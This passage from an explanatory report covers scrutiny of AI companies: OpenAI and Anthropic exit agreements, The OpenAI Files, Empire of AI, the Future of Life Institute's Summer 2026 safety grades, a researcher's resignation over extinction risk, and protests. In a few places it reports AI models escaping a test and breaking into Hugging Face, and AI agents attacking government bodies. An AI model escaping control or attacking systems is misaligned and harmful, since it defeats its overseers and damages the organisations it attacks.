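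Anthropic began removing the terms from its standard agreements on 1 June 2024, two weeks after Piper's first article about OpenAI, but did not tell the public until July. Nobody at Anthropic has said that Piper's reporting prompted the change, but the timing makes it likely. Nanda asked to be released from his agreement, and Anthropic released him in full. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, though Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements.

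Losing a cash payment is much less serious for a departing employee than losing millions of dollars in earned equity, but the two companies' agreements did similar damage to the public. Readers who heard no complaints from former employees could not know that some had promised not to complain.

### *The OpenAI Files*

While Piper published documents that outsiders had never seen, *The OpenAI Files* (2025) mostly collected what others had already reported. Two American watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the website in June 2025. It drew on more than 200 sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It covers safety and secrecy, conflicts of interest, Altman's integrity, and OpenAI's plans to change its legal structure.

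Watchdogs can show how a company's commitments have changed by comparing its statements over time. In 2019 OpenAI described itself as committed to its mission "legally and personally". In December 2024 it planned a new kind of company that would have to balance the public's interest against its shareholders'. Watchdogs compared the two statements and explained what investors stood to gain from OpenAI's plan to remove the limit on their returns. Under the original rules, early investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any further profit was meant for humanity.

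In *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Field highlights the watchdogs' list of Altman's investments. The list includes Helion Energy, Reddit and Stripe, whose businesses all overlapped with OpenAI's. If OpenAI signs a generous contract with a company that Altman partly owns, he may gain even if OpenAI does not. But the list was the watchdogs' best guess, and a possible conflict of interest does not prove that Altman ever acted on one.

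Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told Field that *The OpenAI Files* was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But the publishers' website calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of OpenAI, and the head of the Tech Oversight Project accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members". *The OpenAI Files* is best read as a case against OpenAI. It is useful because it links to many of its sources, so readers can check them.

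OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not reply to Fortune (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Two months later, it subpoenaed Johnston for documents as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Field (2025) found in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which employs Nathan Calvin.

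OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was paying its critics. Johnston said he didn't mind that question, although public tax records showed that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. But OpenAI also asked for the names of all his donors and for every document he had about the company's governance and structure. These included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, who had the most to fear from being identified.

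According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk in court and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He later said that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and might have had Musk's backing. It is not certain that OpenAI was punishing Johnston for *The OpenAI Files*, because the Tech Oversight Project, which published it with him, had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025.

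Even so, the demands were far broader than Kwon's explanation required. A judge in the case was reconsidering an earlier decision in OpenAI's favour after seeing how much the company was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, avoided handing over everything, but every insurer turned him down when he then tried to buy legal insurance. A large newspaper can cope with such demands much more easily.

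### *Empire of AI*

For her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, the journalist Karen Hao spoke to more than 260 people, according to Big Think. More than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI employees and executives, according to The Nation (2025). She also used company memos and messages from OpenAI's internal chat system. She argues that OpenAI resembles a colonial empire, which takes resources and cheap labour from other people and justifies this by claiming to civilise the world. For that part of the book, she reported from countries such as Kenya and Colombia, where she interviewed contract workers who support the industry.

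Hao's reporting also added detail about Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, when the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid". According to Nolan's summary, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff that year that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Sutskever said that Altman should not "have the finger on the button". Dario and Daniela Amodei had earlier described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis now run a rival company, so their criticism may reflect some hostility, but Murati and Sutskever were working for Altman when they expressed their doubts.

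Hao found some evidence against the charge that OpenAI's warnings are marketing. In 2019 the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because of the danger of misuse, and many outside experts dismissed this as a publicity stunt. Hao told Big Think that employees who feared AI had led that decision, over the objections of colleagues who did not fear it. She has met people whose voices trembled when they spoke about AI killing their families. She nevertheless thinks their fears have no scientific basis and, like Bender and Hanna, thinks such talk distracts the public from present harms.

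OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao's book. Shortly before it came out, Altman recommended two other books about the company and complained on X that some people were "intent on twisting things". He did not say what Hao had got wrong, and his post brought her book a lot of attention.

The book did contain a serious error, which OpenAI did not find. Hao compared the water that a planned data centre in Chile would use with the amount used by the residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. A reader, Andy Masley, questioned the figure. Hao (2025) then confirmed that a government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so her comparison overstated the data centre's water use relative to the residents' by a factor of 1,000.

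Hao publicly explained the mistake in the water figure and thanked Masley. The mistake has no bearing on what OpenAI's employees told her about Altman. But Masley could question the figure because outsiders could compare it with other evidence, and they can't check a private conversation with an anonymous source that way. For those conversations, readers have to rely on Hao's care, the number of people she interviewed and whether other reporters hear the same things.

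### How the AI Safety Index works

Journalists know a great deal about OpenAI because it has had bitter internal disputes and many talkative former employees. They know much less about what happens inside DeepSeek or Alibaba. Watchdogs score all the companies on the same questions, which is supposed to correct for this imbalance.

The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Its staff first chose nine companies, mainly for the strength of their models, and 37 indicators in six domains:

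| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Clear thresholds for danger, and people with authority to act on them |
| Existential safety | 4 | A plan for controlling very powerful AI, research on how to do it |
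| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the instructions given to models, positions on AI laws |

The staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also surveyed each company about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their treatment of whistleblowers and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

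Seven outside experts graded the results. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise, gave each company one letter grade per domain, and decided how much each indicator should count.

The institute converts each letter grade into a number, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. If three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain, its score there is 2.43, which is a C+. The company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The published results are consistent with rounding down, so a company gets a letter grade only if its score reaches that grade's number.

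### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Winter 2025 | First edition, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C | D+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | Not graded |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | D- |
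| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D | Not graded |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded | Not graded |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it was 0.02 points short, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The four leading companies have all improved since 2024, although the comparison is rough because the institute has revised its indicators since then.

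Meta has risen furthest in the index. It has published a more detailed safety framework and now pays people who find certain dangerous flaws in its models. These changes do not prove that the index influenced Meta, though research on other industries has found that some firms improve after a bad rating. xAI has fallen. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and they criticised the company because people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of others, including children.

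The companies scored worst on existential safety. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for superintelligence, and scored higher than the rest mainly because they publish research and support outside researchers. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade, so a company could get an F in it and an A in the other five domains and still finish with a B+. For readers who worry mainly about extinction, the existential safety grade is more useful than the overall one.

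Those grades also depend on what the reviewers believe about unsettled science. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Many safety researchers would reply that a company that detects a deceptive model can refuse to release it. A different panel might have given Anthropic a C, but it would have found it harder to justify passing the companies that showed almost no sign of having thought about the problem.

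### Does the index measure safety or disclosure?

The institute's assessment measures both companies' safety practices and their openness, and it cannot fully separate the two. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, an important precaution, because they rarely reveal enough about it.

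Leaving out the information sharing grade and averaging the other five would keep the top four companies in the same order, but it would not remove the effect of disclosure. The safety framework grades also depend on published documents, and the four companies without a framework received a D- or an F in that domain. DeepSeek might have careful engineers who publish nothing about their work. A low grade would still fairly reflect how much reason outsiders have to trust the company, but not how dangerous its models are.

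A company can also benefit from a lack of reporting about it. Reviewers marked down firms for lawsuits, retaliation against employees and other known incidents. When there were no such reports about a company, some reviewers found nothing to grade, while others gave it credit for a clean record. An American company that aggressive reporters cover closely is more likely to have a publicly known bad record.

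Another limit is that reviewers working from documents can see that a company runs many tests but are unlikely to foresee that it will run one dangerously. The index praised OpenAI for the broadest risk assessment of any company, though it gave OpenAI only a C+ in that domain. Its evidence predated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Reviewers can therefore score companies only on what has been disclosed. Before May 2024, a panel reading OpenAI's public documents would have found nothing about its exit agreements, because the agreements forbade anyone to mention them. The index now grades companies on how they treat whistleblowers, and its reviewers lowered Meta's grade for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

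### Is the grader neutral?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the companies' central goal. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, the institute's own call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can be careful and still disagree with the ban, so endorsement does not belong in a measure of safety.

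The effect on the results is small. If reviewers weight all ten information-sharing indicators equally, each can change a company's overall score by at most 0.07 points. That could raise Anthropic to a B- or decide the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart, but it could not change the order of the top four.

The choice of reviewers is a more serious concern. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court and received one of the company's subpoenas. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but her role at Encode looks like one. OpenAI still came second, so there is no obvious sign of bias against it. However, outsiders cannot check how far the reviewers disagreed or whether one was unusually harsh, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing the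 grades without names would help them do so.

Mistral, the French company that came last, objects that the index penalises open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. The objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have their own copy. Companies earn no credit under any of the ten information-sharing indicators for releasing the weights, even though this lets independent researchers study a model in detail. But criminals can also study and alter the model, so a safety index could hardly leave out that risk.

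Openness does not explain Mistral's result, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models and scored higher. The indicator about removing safeguards belongs to the current harms domain, and even an A+ in that domain would have added only about 0.7 points to Mistral's score and raised its grade to a D. Mistral also failed on risk assessment, governance and existential safety, and it had not published a safety framework, which a company can write whether or not its models are open.

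## What happened after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. The first post had more than 150 million views within two days. His criticism is the most widely seen of AI developers so far, though it involved no leaked documents or scores. Afterwards, several of his colleagues agreed with him in public, politicians in Washington and London took up his warning, Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down, and President Trump called such fears a hoax. It is hard to work out how much of this the resignation caused.

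### What Coxon wrote

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. CTV News reported that he had done this for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. Most of the well-known researchers who had left AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had worked on making the models more powerful.

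Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power. He said that the people building them believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives used milder words in the press than in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He believed that people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

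Coxon wrote less about remedies. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes his view that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program), and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions. He thought the pressure to compete was too strong for either company's safety work to overcome, but he did not call that work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

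In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, Coxon said that AI progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. No single discovery made him leave. OpenAI had just used about 10,000 AI agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, and he feared what would happen once AI research went that fast. The break-in at Hugging Face had made it seem plausible to him that AI could escape human control. He said he "definitely" regretted his part in the work. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement.

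Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity had vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owns equity in OpenAI. Other accounts suggest an even shorter stay at Anthropic. TechSpot (2026) says he joined in July, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Either way, Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

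Other critics objected that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he shared no emails and gave no examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing new about either company's practices.

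Coxon exposed no specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later. His accusation of irresponsibility therefore rested on the race between AI companies, which was already public knowledge. He did not need leaked emails to support his most striking factual claim, which was about what AI researchers believe, because other researchers could confirm or deny it.

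### How his colleagues responded

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with what people want and was "not clearly on track" to have one. TechSpot also reported that he considered the risk from current models low.

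Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not the company. Marks also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AIs, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

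Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more such posts:

- Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers.
- Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said it had been his job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.
- Drake Thomas of Anthropic would have given up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and insisted that the fear was not marketing.
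- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely extinction was, but called the pace "frankly terrifying".

Zeteo looked for people who agreed with Coxon, so its list cannot show how common the belief is. Nolan cites a better guide, a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so it is more pessimistic than a direct comparison suggests, but he is not alone in taking the risk seriously.

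The Anthropic employees supported only part of what Coxon had written. They agreed that AI might kill everyone and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Hubinger did not agree that his employer was acting irresponsibly, and he stayed in his job.

Their candour drew little praise. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and Zeteo asked what had taken them so long. Anthropic itself gave CBS a much blander statement that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo, while OpenAI declined to comment.

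### Why did so many people see it?

Two safety researchers had already resigned with much the same message. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their audiences with Coxon's.

| Researcher | Date and job | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
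| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026, Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026, pretraining at Anthropic | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | More than 150 million in two days, 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Reports that he reached 100 million people overnight were probably too high, since the same person can view a post more than once. Seniority cannot explain the gap between the two posts, because Leike had been far more prominent than Coxon.

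One likely reason is timing. When Leike and Sharma resigned, no AI model had yet escaped from a test and attacked a real company. Coxon's warning came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and two days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own worries about the race. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But timing must be only part of the answer, because the July employees' letter came just a week after the news of the break-in, with more than a thousand signatories, and caused a much smaller reaction.

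Lichtenberg emphasises public anger about data centres. Three polling and research organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. People who already resent an industry may be more likely to believe the worst about it.

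This is plausible, but the surveys were about electricity and construction, not extinction. Nobody has shown that people who objected to data centres were especially likely to share Coxon's post. Sharma's resignation does little to test the theory, because it came just as opinion was changing.

The blogger paddo thinks the replies made the resignation much harder to dismiss as one person's opinion, because the head of alignment science at the same company agreed and gave a number. Axios made a similar point in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), calling the warning "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply. Mowshowitz described what happened as a preference cascade, in which people express an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. That fits what Axios' reporters had been hearing for months from dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded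 increasingly frightened.

The view counts give this explanation some support. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views, and the Coxon post it quoted had 24.1 million. But paddo exaggerates in contrasting the reply with silence after earlier resignations. Sam Altman had publicly told Leike that he was right, though Altman did not mention a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, an idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma. The theory explains how a small early advantage can become a huge one, but not where that advantage came from.

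Ordinary publicity was probably one source. The Wall Street Journal quoted Coxon in an exclusive published 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and he gave several interviews that week. The singer Sheryl Crow also told her followers to take him seriously.

Three resignations are too few, and differed in too many ways, to show how much each of these causes mattered. The break-ins and the colleagues' replies look most important, and a cascade seems to have multiplied their effect. Hourly view counts from the first evening would help show whether the post was already spreading unusually fast before Hubinger replied.

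### Politicians respond

On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reported. By the next day the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. On 12 September more than 70 MPs and peers were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support restrictions on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

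Lichtenberg thinks no earlier warning had produced such an immediate response from both American parties. But some of the politicians had begun to act before Coxon resigned. Sanders was already working on his bill, paddo notes. Persuading 70 parliamentarians from scratch in four days would also have been unusually fast. The resignation gave these politicians an audience and an occasion, but it probably changed fewer minds in Parliament and Congress than the dates suggest.

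### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. By pacing he meant deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without stopping it. He began with recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic", and the Hugging Face break-in, both of which were among Coxon's concerns. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

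Coxon and Amodei agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon did not think a private company should decide when to begin the most dangerous stage. According to paddo's summary of Amodei's plan, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

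Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed the need for ways to pace AI development, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who backed Amodei's call. Rivals rarely agree on this in public, but supporting a slower race commits a company to very little until someone specifies how much slower it should be and who would verify compliance.

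Amodei had expressed the essay's main ideas before Coxon resigned. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond, and he later signed the July letter, which asked for tools to pace AI research. The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and the resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner or write more bluntly, but only he and his colleagues could confirm that.

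The blogger paddo dismissed Amodei's agreement with Coxon as something that "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair on 13 September, but less so after a second essay announced in November that Anthropic had delayed a training run.

### Did public opinion change?

The best evidence of a change comes from Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm. Johnston reports that the firm's figures suggested that how much AI matters to people had risen more in one week than in the past year. The comparison uses readings from before and after the resignation, so it can show that a change occurred.

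The survey cannot show how much of the change was due to Coxon, because Amodei's essay and a great deal of television coverage appeared in the same period. Johnston's summary gives neither the question nor the sample size, and if salience had hardly moved all year, even a small rise would have broken the record. Greater salience is also not the same as greater fear, since people who started paying attention to AI because Trump called the fears a hoax would raise it too.

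A second American poll is more detailed but less useful for measuring change. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The pollsters surveyed 1,502 registered voters in September, some of them perhaps before Coxon resigned, for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question in the same way, it is impossible to tell from this result whether the figure had risen. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, which is a warning against judging public opinion by what is popular on X.

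In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern rose after a week of warnings about the technology. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, taken one December, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29 per cent who were very concerned. Because three-quarters of people were already worried, any effect of Coxon's resignation would show up mainly as a move from "somewhat" to "very" concerned. Even a clear increase since that poll could be due to the summer's break-ins.

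A convincing test would require asking the same people the same question just before the resignation, just after it, and some months later. The last answers matter most for politics, because a week of alarm puts little pressure on a legislature that takes a year to pass a bill.

### The backlash

By 10 September, the conservative site Townhall was reporting that the story had become "a lot more complicated", in the headline of an article by Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. Sceptics on X suspected an organised campaign because the Wall Street Journal's article had appeared early and three accounts devoted to AI policy had shared Coxon's posts within 15 minutes. He had evidently arranged his publicity in advance, as people with something important to announce often do. That has no bearing on whether he was right, and it would not explain why Anthropic's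 own employees agreed with him.

The attacks soon widened from Coxon to anyone who warned about AI. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety or donate to it.

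Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, an independent group that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and each rose sharply just afterwards. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay, which recommended outside evaluators, probably drew attention to METR.

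Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, one of several political groups that oppose strict AI rules. But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry connections, and a few left-wing critics who consider talk of extinction hype. He concluded that people who accuse safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign could be accused of the same thing.

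Johnston campaigns against the companies, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, so he is not a neutral observer. His method also has limits. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. Keyword searches miss posts that use other words, and deciding which posts belong to a line of attack requires judgement. Some of the posts made ordinary policy arguments, such as that liability law is enough, and were not smears.

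Johnston calls the backlash "a concerted messaging campaign" and says people close to the AI industry and its political groups pushed it heavily. His evidence shows that such people were posting a great deal, but not that they coordinated. The nine lines of attack rose at the same time, but people who dislike AI regulation would all have posted more that week without speaking to one another, because they were reacting to the same news. Supporters of regulation no doubt posted more as well. Evidence of coordination would be payments, shared instructions, or the same unusual wording appearing in many accounts within minutes.

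He makes a stronger case that people with money and power were amplifying the attacks. The White House can influence a debate about AI law without giving secret instructions. After the president called the danger a hoax, it would be awkward for him to sign a bill against it, and Republicans who had been alarmed on 10 September had a reason to keep quiet.

### What had become law by December?

No American law restricting frontier AI appears to have followed by early December 2026. When paddo wrote in mid-September, an August framework for reviewing AI models was still voluntary and unpublished. In late November, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

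Britain had no law aimed specifically at frontier models either as of 7 October, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to develop a "new global code" for it. But his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the computing infrastructure to build it and British copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal.

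John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted material without permission may have to pay the owners, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. A company with a licence for its data would not have that problem. Narayan also wanted Britain to expand its data centres so it could build some advanced AI of its own, which would weaken his other reason for thinking a ban unnecessary.

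Coxon's resignation and attacks by AI agents both put pressure on British ministers to act. Breese reports that agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Despite news of these attacks, Britain had only a plan for international talks a month after the resignation.

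## Do protests and hunger strikes win support or lose it?

Ten weeks after he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. Most AI protests have been small and legal, but a few people have blocked doors, gone to jail or gone on hunger strike. A tactic can make the public dislike the people who use it and still help their cause, so support for the protesters has to be measured separately from support for the cause.

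### PauseAI and Stop AI

The two best-known protest groups differ most clearly over whether to break the law. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence and forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Felix De Simone, organising director of its American branch, says the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its solution. He wants to keep AI from dividing Americans by party, as climate change has.

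Stop AI opposes superintelligence, and its members have blocked the entrances of AI companies and accepted arrest. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder, has done both and also gone on hunger strike.

Neither group has built a mass movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Turnout has since grown, but only into the hundreds.

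### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin another with Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind's offices in London.

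Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted after about a week and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue.

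Trazzi's demand was well chosen. A company that says it is racing only because its rivals are should find it easy to promise to stop if they all do, since it wouldn't have to act on the promise until then. The strikes received a good deal of press coverage, but UnHerd reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. Hassabis backed Amodei's call for pacing a year later, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

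On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wanted the company to "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). Another protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast.

Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could meet two of them by itself, either by stopping all AI development and spending at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Governments could meet two more, through a treaty to halt AI development or through executive action by California or the federal government against recursive self-improvement.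 He would also leave if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.

The warning label is the most reasonable of these demands, since Anthropic has already told investors that its technology might pose an existential risk. But few passers-by would understand why a new theory of decision-making should end a hunger strike. Trazzi's single request was much easier to explain. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, so Anthropic had not met either of the conditions within its power. He said he could last 40 days or more and would take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed to the label.

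### Marches, blockades and arrests

In February 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the entrance to OpenAI's building in San Francisco. In June 2026, a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, with about a week left to serve after time already served, and insisted that she was "not the one that should be in jail". *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) describes her preparing to surrender the day after her birthday.

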